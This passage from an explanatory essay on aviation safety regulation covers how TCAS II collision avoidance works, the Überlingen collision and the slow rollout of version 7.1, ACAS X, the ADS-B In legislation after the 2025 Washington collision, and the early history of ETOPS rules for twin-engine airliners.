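Usually one unit identifies the threat slightly before the other, and the later one selects the opposite direction. If both select the same direction at the same moment, the aircraft with the higher Mode S address reverses its choice. The address works as a tie-breaker because every address is different and both units have both addresses, but it doesn't reflect which aircraft is better placed to manoeuvre.

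TCAS II displays an advisory to the pilot, who normally disconnects the autopilot and follows it, even if a controller has just given the opposite instruction. Pilots may disregard an advisory if following it would endanger the aircraft, or if they can see the other aircraft and are certain of avoiding it, but they must not manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the advisory. The controller is not responsible for keeping the manoeuvring aircraft apart from others until it returns to its assigned altitude or the controller restores normal separation.

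Most resolution advisories are milder than this one. Suchy (2024), in *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System II (TCAS II) Tutorial*, reports that about 55 percent of those in American monitoring data instructed the crew to keep their vertical speed, 20 percent to reduce it, and about 25 percent to climb or descend.

The unit checks its advice every second. If B descended faster, A's unit could call for 2,500 feet per minute, and the pilot should then respond within 2.5 seconds. The unit can also reverse the direction of its advisory once. When the aircraft have enough vertical separation, it weakens the advisory to limit how far A strays from its assigned altitude. The crew hears "clear of conflict" after the danger has passed.

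### Why the advisories are vertical

A turn would often avoid a collision too, but TCAS II doesn't recommend turns because, as Kuchar and Drumm explain, its bearing estimate is generally not good enough to determine whether to turn left or right. In 1988 the FAA required antennas to be accurate to only 15 degrees. At 9.3 nautical miles, an error of that size puts the other aircraft about 2.4 miles to one side of its true position. Some manufacturers offered antennas accurate to 3 degrees, but even then the error at that distance would be about half a mile. Altitude is much more precise because the other aircraft measures and reports it.

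Vertical advisories also make coordination easier, since there are only two directions to choose from. Near the ground, descending may not be an option, so TCAS II stops issuing "descend" advisories below 1,100 feet above the ground and issues no resolution advisories below about 1,000 feet. Some aircraft cannot climb fast enough at high altitude, so the installer can set the unit not to issue "climb" advisories there.

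Version 7.0 introduced one use for bearing, allowing the unit to withhold or cancel a resolution advisory if range and bearing together show that two aircraft will pass well apart horizontally. This filter works well only when both aircraft fly very straight. Otherwise, according to Suchy, crews can still receive advisories about aircraft three nautical miles away.

### One algorithm for every manufacturer

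The FAA usually specifies how well equipment must perform and leaves the design to the manufacturer. TCAS II is unusual because most of its minimum performance standard consisted of computer algorithms, as *TCAS Development and the Federal Role* pointed out. The 1989 rule officially allowed a variety of designs for everything except the logic that coordinates two aircraft, but the standard specified much more. Its 2008 edition, DO-185B, contains a complete description of the collision-avoidance logic, from tracking other aircraft to choosing an advisory.

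Manufacturers could still compete on the rest of the equipment. They could sell a more accurate antenna than the FAA required and show traffic on a separate screen, on the weather radar display or inside the vertical speed indicator. TCAS II has a performance standard for its antenna and a design standard for its logic.

The need for coordination explains only part of what the standard fixes. Two units have to exchange the same messages and break ties in the same way, but the rest of their logic can differ. Versions 7.0 and 7.1 work together despite having different rules for reversing an advisory, and in simulations a mixed pair was about as safe as a matched one.

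A common algorithm also makes safety much easier to test. If three manufacturers each wrote their own logic, engineers would have to study six pairings and repeat half of that work whenever one company changed its logic. With one algorithm, a single set of simulations covers every manufacturer's equipment. Pilots who move between aircraft also get the same advice in the same situation.

The disadvantage is that every aircraft shares the same mistakes, such as the fault in the reversal logic exposed by the 2002 collision at Überlingen, Germany. A manufacturer that finds a better method also cannot simply put it in its next model. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes the logic as difficult to modify and poorly suited to new sources of position data, two of the problems that TCAS II's successor, ACAS X, was meant to solve.

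### Writing the logic down and checking it

If every manufacturer has to build the same algorithm, they all need to interpret its description the same way. Engineers first wrote the logic in pseudocode, an informal notation that resembles a computer program. Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist then at the University of California, Irvine, led a group that turned it into a formal specification, one with rules precise enough to analyze mathematically.

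The group used the Requirements State Machine Language (RSML), which it had developed for the purpose. A state machine describes a system as a set of possible states and the conditions for moving between them. This suits TCAS II, which sorts nearby aircraft into four threat levels and moves them between levels as they pass or fail its tests. *Requirements Specification for Process-Control Systems* (Leveson, Heimdahl and colleagues, 1992) sets out the method. The group wanted aviation experts who were not computer scientists or mathematicians to be able to read and review the specification, because they were the most likely to notice a wrong rule.

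The work began as a research project, but the FAA officials and industry committee responsible for TCAS II liked the language and adopted it for the official specification. Leveson (1998) recalls in *Designing a Requirements Specification Language for Reactive Systems* that her group helped prepare the specification. It was about 400 pages long, according to *TCAS specification*, a slide from a later study of the March 1993 version. Computer scientists translated a large part of a preliminary version for a model checker, a program that searches a system's possible states for any that break a stated rule.

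This kind of checking can find contradictions and gaps in the logic, but it cannot establish whether the logic's assumptions about pilots and traffic are correct. The developers tested those assumptions by running millions of computer simulations, putting pilots in simulators and flying prototypes. Northwest Airlines flew about 2,500 hours with early equipment, in addition to the United trial described earlier.

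Some assumptions about TCAS II turned out to be wrong. Before it entered service, a study of radar data found that 90 percent of conflicts would require an aircraft to move less than 300 feet vertically. It concluded that an aircraft following an advisory was very unlikely to get in the way of a third aircraft. In service, pilots often climbed or descended much more than 300 feet and disrupted controllers' plans. Version 7.0 included changes to reduce these movements.

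### How much it reduces the risk

Midair collisions are so rare that researchers measure TCAS II mainly by near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They simulate the same encounters with and without TCAS and calculate a risk ratio:

Risk ratio = probability of a near mid-air collision with TCAS ÷ probability without TCAS.

A ratio of 10 percent means TCAS eliminates nine-tenths of the near-collisions in the simulation. Earlier safety studies cited by the FAA found ratios below 10 percent.

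In *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1*, Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar (2009) simulated 500,000 encounters for the FAA. They generated the encounters from a statistical model of American traffic, built from nine months of radar data covering 24 million flight hours and 393,077 real encounters. Without TCAS, about three in every 1,000 simulated encounters ended in a near-collision. They also compared their results with those from an earlier model based on European traffic.

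| Encounter | Version 7.0, US traffic | Version 7.1, US traffic | Version 7.0, European traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both crews follow their advisories | 1.61% | 1.59% | 2.0% |
| One crew ignores its advisory | 9.85% | 9.61% | 23.1% |
| Other aircraft has a transponder but no TCAS | 12.46% | 12.29% | 23.1% |

The choice of traffic model made much more difference than the version of TCAS. In the American model, 60 to 75 percent of aircraft were in level flight, compared with 35 to 55 percent in the European one. The path of a climbing or descending aircraft is harder for TCAS II to predict, so the system performs worse in the European encounters.

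TCAS also causes some near-collisions. When both crews respond to their advisories, these account for 0.31 percentage points of the 1.59 percent of risk that remains. When one crew ignores its advisory, they account for 4.27 points of the 9.61 percent that remains, or nearly half. In those encounters, the aircraft that responds may move into the path of the one that does not.

These conditions favour TCAS II. The simulated pilots either respond exactly as the standard assumes or do nothing, and none manoeuvres in the wrong direction. Each encounter in the main simulation involves only two aircraft. Every aircraft reports its altitude, and the researchers selected the radar encounters for their model with a filter meant to find situations that TCAS should be able to resolve. The reduction of more than 98 percent therefore shows what the logic can do when everyone follows it, rather than its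 effect on real collisions.

### Pilots who do not follow the advice

Real pilots behave differently from the simulated ones. Kuchar and Drumm studied advisories around Boston from June 2005 to January 2006 and found that only 13 percent of responses to climb advisories were as fast and strong as assumed in the TCAS logic. In 63 percent, the pilots moved in the right direction but too slowly or gently, and in 24 percent they moved in the opposite direction.

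According to more recent FAA figures, reported by the aviation news outlet The Air Current, 65 percent of pilots comply with climb advisories and 70 percent with descend advisories. Compliance falls sharply closer to the ground. These figures may not conflict with the Boston ones, since 76 percent of the Boston pilots at least moved in the right direction.

The simulation results allow a rough estimate of how much imperfect compliance could raise the risk of collision. If each crew independently has a 65 percent chance of responding properly and otherwise does nothing, both would respond in 42 percent of encounters, one in 46 percent and neither in 12 percent. Assuming TCAS gives no benefit when neither responds, the overall risk ratio for American traffic would be about 17 percent, more than ten times the ratio with perfect compliance.

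This estimate may be too pessimistic, because many pilots disregard an advisory when they can see the other aircraft. Near Boston's parallel runways, for example, controllers may let pilots keep their own distance by sight in good weather. TCAS II has no information about that arrangement and may still issue an advisory. But the estimate leaves out pilots who move the wrong way, and they can be more dangerous than those who do nothing.

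### False and unnecessary alerts

A badly installed unit, or signals from a ground station under test, can produce an alert about an aircraft that doesn't exist. The FAA calls these alerts phantoms and considers them easy to correct once pilots report them.

Unnecessary alerts, which occur when no collision would have happened, are harder to eliminate because the equipment is working as designed. A common case is an aircraft climbing quickly towards an altitude 1,000 feet below another aircraft. Its pilot intends to level off, but TCAS II has data only on the aircraft's present speed and direction. Suchy notes that such alerts are unnecessary only in hindsight, since a pilot who failed to level off would create a real danger.

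The logic can delay the advisory to the level aircraft by up to five seconds in case the other one levels off. In the example of jets A and B, A's crew might then get no advisory if B was about to stop its descent. A longer delay would prevent more unnecessary alerts, but it would leave less time to escape when the danger was real.

Around Boston, TCAS II issued 1,725 resolution advisories in about 200,000 flight hours, or one every 116 hours. That was typically about ten times the rate around European airports. Kuchar and Drumm attributed the difference partly to American controllers' greater use of visual separation and partly to the large number of small aircraft. Olszta and Olson (2011) report in *Characterization and Analysis of Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Resolution Advisories* that some aviation organisations wanted fewer advisories, especially where pilots saw them as unnecessary.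 Frequent unnecessary alerts interrupt crews at busy moments and may lead them to distrust the system.

### The 90 percent fall in collision risk

Midair collision risk has fallen by 90 percent since Congress required TCAS in 1987, "thanks in part" to the technology, according to a 2024 FAA presentation cited by The Air Current. Other protections also improved during the same period.

Kuchar and Drumm found a fall of about the same size over a longer period. Between 1970 and 2004, the rate of midair collisions fell to about a tenth of its earlier level, while jet airliners' flying hours more than quadrupled worldwide. They credited better air traffic surveillance and constant improvement of operating procedures. TCAS II did not enter regular service until 1990, so it cannot explain any improvement before then. In the United States, the 1988 rule on altitude-reporting transponders also helped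 controllers, whether or not an airliner had TCAS II.

Airline accidents suggest that the fall was real, but they don't show how much of it was due to TCAS. Two collisions in American airspace involved large airliners in the 15 years before 1989. After the TCAS requirement took full effect at the end of 1993, no American commercial airliner was in a midair collision for 31 years. If collisions had continued at the earlier rate, the chance of such a long gap would have been less than 2 percent, assuming a Poisson distribution. The two counts don't cover exactly the same aircraft, but traffic grew over the period, which would have made a long gap even less likely.

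The simulations are better evidence of TCAS II's own effect because they change the equipment and keep the traffic the same. They suggest that, even with imperfect pilots, TCAS II prevents most of the near-collisions that remain after controllers and procedures have failed. They cannot show how often controllers and procedures fail, which also affects the number of collisions.

On 29 January 2025, a regional jet and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, D.C. The jet's crew received a traffic advisory about 19 seconds before impact. They received no resolution advisory because the aircraft were only about 300 feet above the ground, well below the altitude at which TCAS II stops issuing them. The NTSB found that the equipment had worked as its standard required.

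## How a mandated collision-avoidance system gets changed

After the Cerritos collision, Congress and the FAA required every large American airliner to use the same collision-avoidance algorithm, and Europe later did the same. To correct a fault in that algorithm, engineers have to change the standard, and airlines then have to change the equipment in thousands of aircraft. The time this takes is a fair measure of lock-in. For the most serious fault yet found in TCAS II, about 15 years passed between the first warning about the fault and the deadline for every airliner in European airspace to carry the correction.

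### The early revisions

TCAS II entered service in the United States in 1990 with version 6.0 of its logic. Versions 6.04 and 6.04a followed, then version 7.0 in 2000, according to GlobalSpec, a catalogue of technical standards. The early revisions dealt mostly with unnecessary alerts, which crews noticed as soon as they began using the equipment.

Version 7.0 also extended the unit's ability to reverse a resolution advisory, from "climb" to "descend" or the other way round. A reversal may be needed because an advisory can become wrong within seconds if one crew does something unexpected. Version 6.04a could reverse an advisory only if the other aircraft had no TCAS, but version 7.0 could also do so when both aircraft had it, as Zeitlin, Arino and Kuchar (2006) explain in *Improving the Resolution Advisory Reversal Logic of the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*.

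Europe began requiring collision-avoidance equipment in January 2000 for aircraft with more than 30 seats or weighing more than 15,000 kilograms, and allowed exceptions until September 2001. In 2000, specialists identified a weakness in the new reversal logic, according to Eurocontrol's *Collision risk due to TCAS safety issues* (2010). Airlines were therefore still installing version 7.0 when specialists knew it might need correcting.

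### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 was flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 was carrying cargo from Bergamo to Brussels. Their paths crossed at right angles over southern Germany at about 36,000 feet. The German accident investigation bureau (BFU) reconstructed what followed in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

The Zurich controller responsible for both aircraft was working alone at two screens while his colleague rested, a practice his managers had tolerated for years. He was busy with a delayed Airbus, and technicians had disabled the visual conflict alert and the main telephone lines for maintenance. Controllers in Karlsruhe received their own alarm two minutes before the collision and tried eleven times to telephone him.

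He noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. TCAS then told them to climb.

| Seconds before collision | Distance, nautical miles | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9.9 | Both crews receive a traffic advisory |
| 36 | 7.1 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 35 | about 7 | Both aircraft begin to descend |
| 22 | 4.3 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster |
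| 13 | about 2.5 | The Boeing's crew report a "TCAS descent", but the controller does not hear them |
| 8 | 1.5 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died, 52 of them children. The two units had based their advisories on an altitude difference of only about 50 feet. The Boeing was slightly lower, so its unit issued a descend advisory. If it had been slightly higher, the advisories would presumably have agreed with the controller's instruction.

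A Eurocontrol simulation found that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed their first advisories. But the rules did not clearly require this. An ICAO technical annex warned pilots not to manoeuvre against an advisory, while ICAO's operating procedures let them use their best judgement. The Tupolev's manual prohibited such manoeuvres in one place, but in another it described watching for other aircraft and obeying controllers as the most important ways to avoid a collision. Its crew had completed TCAS training but had not practised in a simulator.

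The BFU listed the late instruction and the Tupolev crew's manoeuvre as immediate causes. It also blamed Zurich's staffing practices and the incomplete and partly contradictory rules on TCAS. Manufacturers had to follow a detailed standard for the algorithm, but pilots had no equally clear standard for responding to its advisories. ICAO has since told pilots to follow an advisory even when a controller contradicts it, a change that required training but no new equipment.

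### Why TCAS II did not reverse its advice

Once both aircraft were descending, the safest answer might have been for the Boeing to climb and the Tupolev to continue down. Version 7.0 could order such a reversal only under these conditions:

- The new direction had to give more separation at the closest approach than the old one, and more than 100 feet.
- The aircraft already had to be more than 100 feet apart vertically in the new direction.
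- At least nine seconds had to have passed since the first advisory.
- At least four seconds had to remain before the predicted collision.

The designers wanted to prevent frequent reversals, which might make pilots distrust the system. But the two aircraft descended at nearly the same rate and stayed within 100 feet of each other, so the logic kept its original advice.

A second weakness was that version 7.0 kept an advisory for as long as it predicted the advice would work, and it calculated this as if the aircraft's own crew were following the advice. If the crew did the opposite, the unit would keep recommending a manoeuvre that could succeed only if they obeyed. At Überlingen the Tupolev had priority because it had the lower Mode S address, but its crew were not following their advisory.

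Engineers had written a correction, Change Proposal 112, before the accident. Eurocontrol simulated the collision with this change and found that TCAS would have reversed its advice. The aircraft would then have passed safely if the Boeing's crew had responded.

### Fifteen years from warning to compliance

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2000 | Specialists identify the weakness |
| 2001 | Two airliners nearly collide over Japan after one crew follow a controller instead of TCAS |
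| July 2002 | Überlingen collision |
| 2005 | RTCA publishes a safety analysis of an improved correction |
| October 2006 | Zeitlin and colleagues ask regulators to begin work on requiring it |
| June 2008 | RTCA approves the version 7.1 standard |
| September 2008 | EUROCAE, the European standards body, approves it |
| December 2009 | The European regulator updates its equipment standard |
| December 2011 | The European Union publishes its requirement |
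| 1 March 2012 | European deadline for newly built aircraft |
| 1 January 2014 | ICAO deadline for new installations |
| 1 December 2015 | European deadline for existing aircraft |
| 1 January 2017 | ICAO deadline for all units |

The reference article *TCAS II version 7.1* is the source for the 2008 approvals, and a member notice from the business aviation association NBAA (2012) for the European deadlines.

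Some of the first eight years went into improving the correction. The original proposal would have helped in only about half of the relevant encounters between two aircraft with TCAS, because only the unit with priority could start a reversal. In the improved version, CP112E, the unit checks whether its own aircraft is moving in the direction it advised. If not, it bases its predictions on the actual movement. CP112E also relaxed the 100-foot condition.

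The RTCA committee then had CP112E checked in five separate evaluations. The FAA and MIT Lincoln Laboratory ran five million artificial encounters, timed to be as difficult as possible for TCAS. Other engineers read the proposed logic line by line and found and corrected a few significant errors. A mistake in CP112E would have gone into every manufacturer's equipment, so the committee could not easily skip these checks.

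The delay after 2008 is harder to justify on engineering grounds. Eurocontrol's *Decision criteria for regulatory measures on TCAS II version 7.1* (2008) compared fifteen timetables for introducing the new version, some of which assumed that most airlines would wait until the last months before the deadline. According to the aviation news outlet FlightGlobal, the study recommended a fast transition and warned that even a two-year delay would seriously reduce the benefit. FlightGlobal later reported that the European Commission agreed the upgrade was urgently needed. But the requirement came more than three years after RTCA approved the standard, and airlines then had another four years to upgrade existing aircraft.

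The new "level off" instruction also drew objections. One respondent, evidently Boeing, argued in comments published by the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) that pilots misread the old instruction only in aircraft that showed it on the vertical speed indicator. Boeing's current models showed it on the main flight display, and the respondent knew of no similar problem there. It is hard to make such distinctions in a single standard, so the new instruction applied to both kinds of aircraft.

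### What the delay cost

To estimate the danger, Zeitlin and colleagues started with two failures of the reversal logic at one major European airline. The airline had flown about 423,000 hours in the 14 months concerned, which gives 4.7 failures per million flight hours. Aircraft flew about 12.5 million hours a year in Europe, and the researchers estimated that 0.46 percent of such failures would end in a collision:

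4.7 × 12.5 × 0.0046 ≈ 0.27 collisions a year, or about one every four years.

Because the researchers had only two events to work from, their 95 percent confidence interval for the failure rate was wide, from 0.57 to 17 per million hours. The same calculation then gives between one collision every 30 years and about one a year.

The 2008 study estimated one collision every three years with version 7.0, more than 25 times the tolerable rate for equipment failures. If the whole fleet had version 7.1, it estimated one every twelve years. On those figures, each year without the upgrade added a quarter of an expected collision. That adds up to almost two expected collisions between the standard's approval in June 2008 and the December 2015 deadline, minus any that airlines prevented by upgrading early.

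Europe had no second collision of this kind before the deadline. Estimates of one every three or four years implied at least three between Überlingen and the end of 2015, so they were probably too high, though pilots may also have followed their advisories more reliably after 2002. Regulators had to decide without knowing this, and their own experts were telling them that the risk was intolerable.

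The correction was worthwhile, but its measured benefit depended heavily on the traffic. In simulations built to reproduce the fault, CP112E reduced near-collisions by 46 percent. It helped less at low altitude, where the first advisory comes only 15 to 20 seconds before the closest approach, leaving little time to detect that a pilot is not complying. In ordinary European traffic, when one crew ignored its advisory, the risk ratio fell from 23.1 to 20.2 percent. The American simulations described earlier found a smaller gain.

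An airline could benefit from upgrading before others did. If only one of the two aircraft in an encounter had CP112E, the European risk ratio was 21.7 percent, about halfway between the old and new figures. This weakens a common explanation of lock-in, that nobody can switch until everyone else does. The bigger obstacle was probably that each airline had to pay for the upgrade, while the risk to any one of its aircraft was extremely small.

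The FAA never required existing aircraft to adopt version 7.1. Its guidance still allows version 7.0 and, in some aircraft, an enhanced form of version 6.04a, so aircraft can legally fly in American airspace with logic that predates the Überlingen accident.

### How ACAS X chooses an advisory

The FAA began developing ACAS X in the late 2000s. TCAS II applies a series of rules and thresholds, while ACAS X compares the expected penalty for each possible advisory and for giving none. ACAS X still calculates when two aircraft will be closest, but it does not assume that the other aircraft will keep flying in a straight line.

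Its designers start with a probabilistic model of an encounter. The model describes each situation by quantities such as the aircraft's altitudes, vertical speeds and time to closest approach, and gives the probability of every situation that could follow one second later. For example, the other aircraft might keep descending or level off, and the pilot might respond to an advisory immediately, slowly or not at all.

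The designers then assign a penalty to each outcome. The penalty is very high for a near-collision, small for an alert, and somewhat larger for reversing or strengthening an alert. These penalties determine how much extra risk is worth accepting to spare pilots an unnecessary alert.

The lowest expected cost from situation *s* is:

C(*s*) = min over *a* of [c(*s*, *a*) + Σ P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) × C(*s′*)]

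Here *a* is an advisory, c(*s*, *a*) is its immediate cost, and P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) is the probability that it leads to situation *s′* one second later. Computers solve this by dynamic programming. They start at the closest approach, where the outcome is clear, and work backwards one second at a time, using the costs already calculated for later situations.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a near-collision carries a penalty of 1,000 and an alert a penalty of 10. If the unit alerts the crew now, a 0.1 percent risk of near-collision remains, so the expected penalty is 10 + 1 = 11. If it waits a second, there is an 80 percent chance that the other aircraft will level off and no alert will be needed. Otherwise the unit must alert the crew then, leaving a 0.5 percent risk and an expected penalty of 10 + 5 = 15. The expected penalty for waiting is therefore 0.2 × 15 = 3, so the unit waits.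 If the later alert would leave a 5 percent risk, the expected penalty for waiting would be 0.2 × 60 = 12, and the unit would alert the crew at once.

The calculation is far too large for equipment in an aircraft to perform during an encounter, so the designers run it in advance and store the results in a lookup table. In flight, the unit estimates the situation from its sensors, allows for measurement uncertainty, and selects the advisory with the lowest cost in the table.

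This should make the logic easier to revise. Engineers who want fewer alerts near airports can change a cost or a probability and compute a new table, instead of rewriting rules that interact with one another. They still have to test the new table, and because it belongs to a common standard, a committee has to approve it and airlines have to install it. ACAS X shortens the engineering work, but not the time it takes to get an approved standard into every aircraft, which was seven years for version 7.1 in Europe.

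### Approval without a mandate

According to The Air Current, the aeroplane version of ACAS X reduces nuisance alerts by 65 percent and the risk of a midair collision by 20 percent. Pilots may also respond more readily to its advisories, as studies have found they do when nuisance alerts are rarer.

The FAA issued technical standard orders in 2020 for two versions of ACAS X: ACAS Xa for ordinary aeroplane operations and ACAS Xo for special ones such as approaches to closely spaced runways. By March 2026 it had not certified a commercial product. No operating rule requires airlines to buy ACAS X, and they already comply with the existing rule by carrying TCAS II.

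In 2022 the FAA stopped accepting applications to certify new TCAS systems. This encourages manufacturers to base new designs on ACAS X but does not require airlines to replace working units. For many airlines, switching would cost more than a software upgrade, because ACAS X requires ADS-B In, which is still uncommon in airliners. ACAS X must also meet a stricter software and hardware assurance level than simple traffic displays, because pilots must obey its resolution advisories. Collision-avoidance systems cost at least ten times as much as those displays.

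The FAA would also struggle to show that the benefits of a mandate exceeded its costs. TCAS II barely passed that test on the agency's most favorable assumptions, even though it replaced no earlier system. ACAS X would remove only about a fifth of the risk that remains with TCAS II.

In Europe, the wording of the law was a further obstacle. The 2011 regulation required version 7.1 specifically, so even a better system would not have satisfied it. An amendment prepared by EASA adds ACAS Xa to the definition of compulsory collision-avoidance equipment, alongside version 7.1, so that airlines can use either.

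### The 2025 collision near Washington

The collision near Washington on 29 January 2025 killed all 67 people on board the regional jet and the Army Black Hawk helicopter. TCAS warned the jet's crew of traffic, but the jet was too low for the system to issue instructions to climb or descend.

TCAS II withholds resolution advisories at low altitude partly because of the transponders of the 1970s and 1980s. Their replies did not show whether an aircraft was in flight or on the ground, so a landing airliner might have received an advisory to avoid a parked aircraft. It might also have received one about an aircraft landing normally on a parallel runway. More advanced transponders can report whether an aircraft is on the ground, but the committee never lowered the altitude limits.

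ACAS Xa has the same limits. Its designers kept them so that crews trained on TCAS II would find the new system familiar. Yet experts at the NTSB's hearing generally agreed that ACAS Xa might be better at recognizing real threats near the ground. Lock-in therefore preserved limits whose original technical reason may no longer apply.

Lower limits still call for caution because an aircraft about to land has little room to descend and may be unable to climb quickly. Pilots would also have to remember different limits while the fleet contained both systems. The NTSB therefore asked the FAA to study lower limits for ACAS Xa before making any change.

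It also recommended, for the first time, that the FAA require ACAS X on every aircraft that now carries TCAS, and on helicopters in the controlled airspace around the busiest airports. The Black Hawk, like most helicopters, had no collision-avoidance system. Investigators found that ACAS X would have alerted the helicopter's pilots to the jet 73 seconds before impact. A version for helicopters, ACAS Xr, can recommend turns and treats the ground as another aircraft to avoid, which may let it give instructions at low altitude. The standard for ACAS Xr was still unfinished in March 2026.

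Aircraft in most American airspace already have to carry ADS-B Out, which broadcasts their position, but they don't have to carry a receiver for those broadcasts, known as ADS-B In. A receiver and display would show pilots nearby traffic sooner and more precisely than TCAS II does.

### The ROTOR and ALERT Acts

The Senate's ROTOR Act would have required ADS-B In on nearly all civil and military aircraft wherever they must carry ADS-B Out. It would have required only an FAA plan for ACAS X. The NTSB and the victims' families supported the bill, and the Senate passed it unanimously in December 2025.

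House leaders brought the ROTOR Act to a vote on 24 February 2026 under a fast procedure that allows no amendments and requires a two-thirds majority. The vote was 264 to 133, as AVweb reported in *House Fails To Advance ROTOR Act*. The bill needed 265 votes, so it failed by one.

Sam Graves, chairman of the House transportation committee, objected to "a blanket mandate that limits the aviation community to one technology". He and other House leaders supported the ALERT Act, which relied more on performance standards and FAA rulemaking. They said it addressed all 50 NTSB recommendations. An early version required only the "capability" to receive ADS-B In information, covered fewer civil aircraft than the ROTOR Act and left out military aircraft. Senators criticized it as too vague.

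The House passed a revised ALERT Act by 396 to 10 in April. According to AVweb's *House Passes ALERT Act* (2026), the revised bill required ADS-B In wherever aircraft need ADS-B Out, but let private operators use portable units. It also supported equipping future airliners with next-generation collision avoidance. The two bills had become much more similar, though they still differed on how much to prescribe about the equipment.

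### One technology or a required result

Graves's objection is the standard argument against design standards, and the history of TCAS II gives it some support. Once a law names a device, adopting a better one may require a new law. But the objection is weak for the ADS-B receiver. The government has already fixed the format of the signals, as it did for transponders, so most manufacturers would build much the same radio under a performance standard requiring pilots to have the information those signals carry.

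The argument for a performance standard is stronger when applied to the cockpit. The Black Hawk's crew are believed to have had ADS-B In traffic on tablets strapped to their knees, but the Army trained pilots not to look at the tablets while flying low. A law that required only ADS-B In might have been satisfied by equipment that could not have helped them. A performance standard could instead require an audible warning a certain number of seconds before a predicted collision, whether it came from a tablet, an instrument panel or ACAS X.

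Someone would then have to choose that number and show that each product met it. This is slower than ordering airlines to buy a receiver, and aircraft could fly without either for years while the FAA wrote the rule. Fabrice Kunzi, who helped develop an early ADS-B traffic alerting system and advises the victims' families, told The Air Current that a direct requirement would give aircraft at least the technology of the 2000s. It would also prepare them for ACAS X, which needs the same receiver.

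The bills also did not fit neatly into the two kinds of standard. The early version of the ALERT Act would have required the FAA to make ACAS Xa announce another aircraft's direction, distance, relative altitude and vertical movement. That is a detailed design requirement. To meet it, the committee would have to reopen its finished standard, which could further delay the first commercial product.

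On 17 November 2026, the leaders of the House and Senate transportation committees announced an agreement in principle to require aircraft with ADS-B Out to carry ADS-B In as well, the central requirement of the ROTOR Act (Walsh, 2026, *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*). The Air Line Pilots Association welcomed the agreement but wanted the equipment built into the cockpit, with visual and audible alerts, instead of portable devices.

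Congress had not yet passed the agreement when Walsh reported it the next day. Senator Ted Cruz, chairman of the Senate committee, expected it to become law before the end of the congressional term. The committees were still negotiating the requirements for military aircraft, including helicopters like the one in the collision.

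## How twin-engine aircraft were allowed longer routes

Congress made collision avoidance uniform by ordering airlines to carry a device, whereas the rules for twin-engine airliners began with a prohibition. From 1953 an American airline could not normally fly a twin more than an hour from an airport. Since 1977 the FAA has granted exceptions to airlines whose aircraft and engines met its conditions, allowing them to fly longer and longer times from an airport. These exceptions grew into ETOPS, and they meant that a manufacturer had to prove its engines were reliable before its customers could fly twins across an ocean.

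### The 60-minute rule

*Engines Turn or Passengers Swim* (DeSantis, 2013), a legal history of ETOPS, reports that in 1952 an aircraft piston engine failed about once every 4,000 hours, and puts double failures at one every 8 million flight hours. The second rate follows from the first, because an aircraft with two engines loses one about every 2,000 hours, and the chance that the other fails within the next hour is 1 in 4,000. A fleet of 200 twins, each flying 2,500 hours a year, could expect a double failure every 16 years.

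More powerful piston engines failed more often. A four-engine aircraft had more engines to spare than a twin of the same size, and each engine could be smaller and so more reliable.

American regulators had limited twin-engine aircraft since at least 1936, when airlines had to show a landing field at least every 100 miles along the route. The 1953 rule required aircraft with fewer than four engines to stay within 60 minutes of a suitable airport, at cruising speed with one engine stopped. For a jet that cruises at 400 knots on one engine, that is 400 nautical miles. The rule applied over land as well as sea. It had little effect on airlines at first, because the twins of the time could not fly far enough to cross an ocean.

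Jet engines have fewer moving parts than piston engines, and making them more powerful did not make them less reliable. In 1958 the FAA required an overhaul at least every 1,000 hours, but by 1968 it required one only every 8,000 hours. In 1964 the agency exempted three-engine aircraft from the 60-minute rule, partly because they would still have two engines after losing one, but twins remained under the rule.

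Other countries were more lenient. In 1953 ICAO had recommended a 90-minute limit, measured at normal cruising speed with all engines running. The American method used the slower speed of a twin flying on one engine, so ICAO's limit allowed a twin to go about as far from an airport as a 120-minute American limit would. From 1976 airlines flew the Airbus A300, a twin, across the North Atlantic and the Indian Ocean under the ICAO limit. Their experience was useful evidence, but an ICAO study group found in 1983 that the 90-minute figure was only guidance and had no rationale. An ICAO official wrote that its drafters had never had twins in mind.

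### From 75 minutes to 180

The FAA granted its first exceptions in 1977. It let Eastern Air Lines fly A300s up to 75 minutes from an airport on the New York to San Juan route, and gave Air Florida similar permission for a route to Haiti. The western Atlantic was an easy place to start because it had many airports, good communications and stable weather.

Boeing wanted to sell the 767, a long-range twin-engine aircraft, for flights across the North Atlantic. J. Lynn Helms, the FAA administrator who had chosen TCAS, told a Boeing vice president that it would be "a cold day in hell" before he allowed such flights. Helms worried more about what would follow an engine failure than about the failure itself. An aircraft on one engine has to descend, possibly to altitudes where ice forms, and the remaining engine must then supply electricity, hydraulic power and de-icing as well as thrust. Boeing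 offered extra sources of electrical power and better fire suppression in the cargo hold, which reportedly won him over before he left office in January 1984.

A representative of British airline pilots objected that long flights by twins would amount to single-engine passenger flights over water, which regulators did not permit even over land. Richard Taylor of Boeing replied that a third or fourth engine helps only when two engines fail for unrelated reasons, and that such failures had become extremely rare. Extra engines do not help when all of them stop for the same reason, such as running out of fuel. Both arguments had merit, because the safety of a twin depends on how often it loses an engine and on how well it can fly afterwards, and the FAA set conditions for each.

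On 1 February 1985, TWA flew a 767 from Boston to Paris under a 75-minute exception to the 60-minute rule. The exception shortened the route by only 76 nautical miles, but the 767 burned about 10,000 pounds of fuel an hour, compared with 17,000 for the three-engine aircraft that usually made the flight. That June, the FAA issued an advisory circular describing how airlines could obtain a 120-minute limit. The circular was not binding, but it had unusual force because an airline that did not satisfy the FAA remained under the 60-minute rule.

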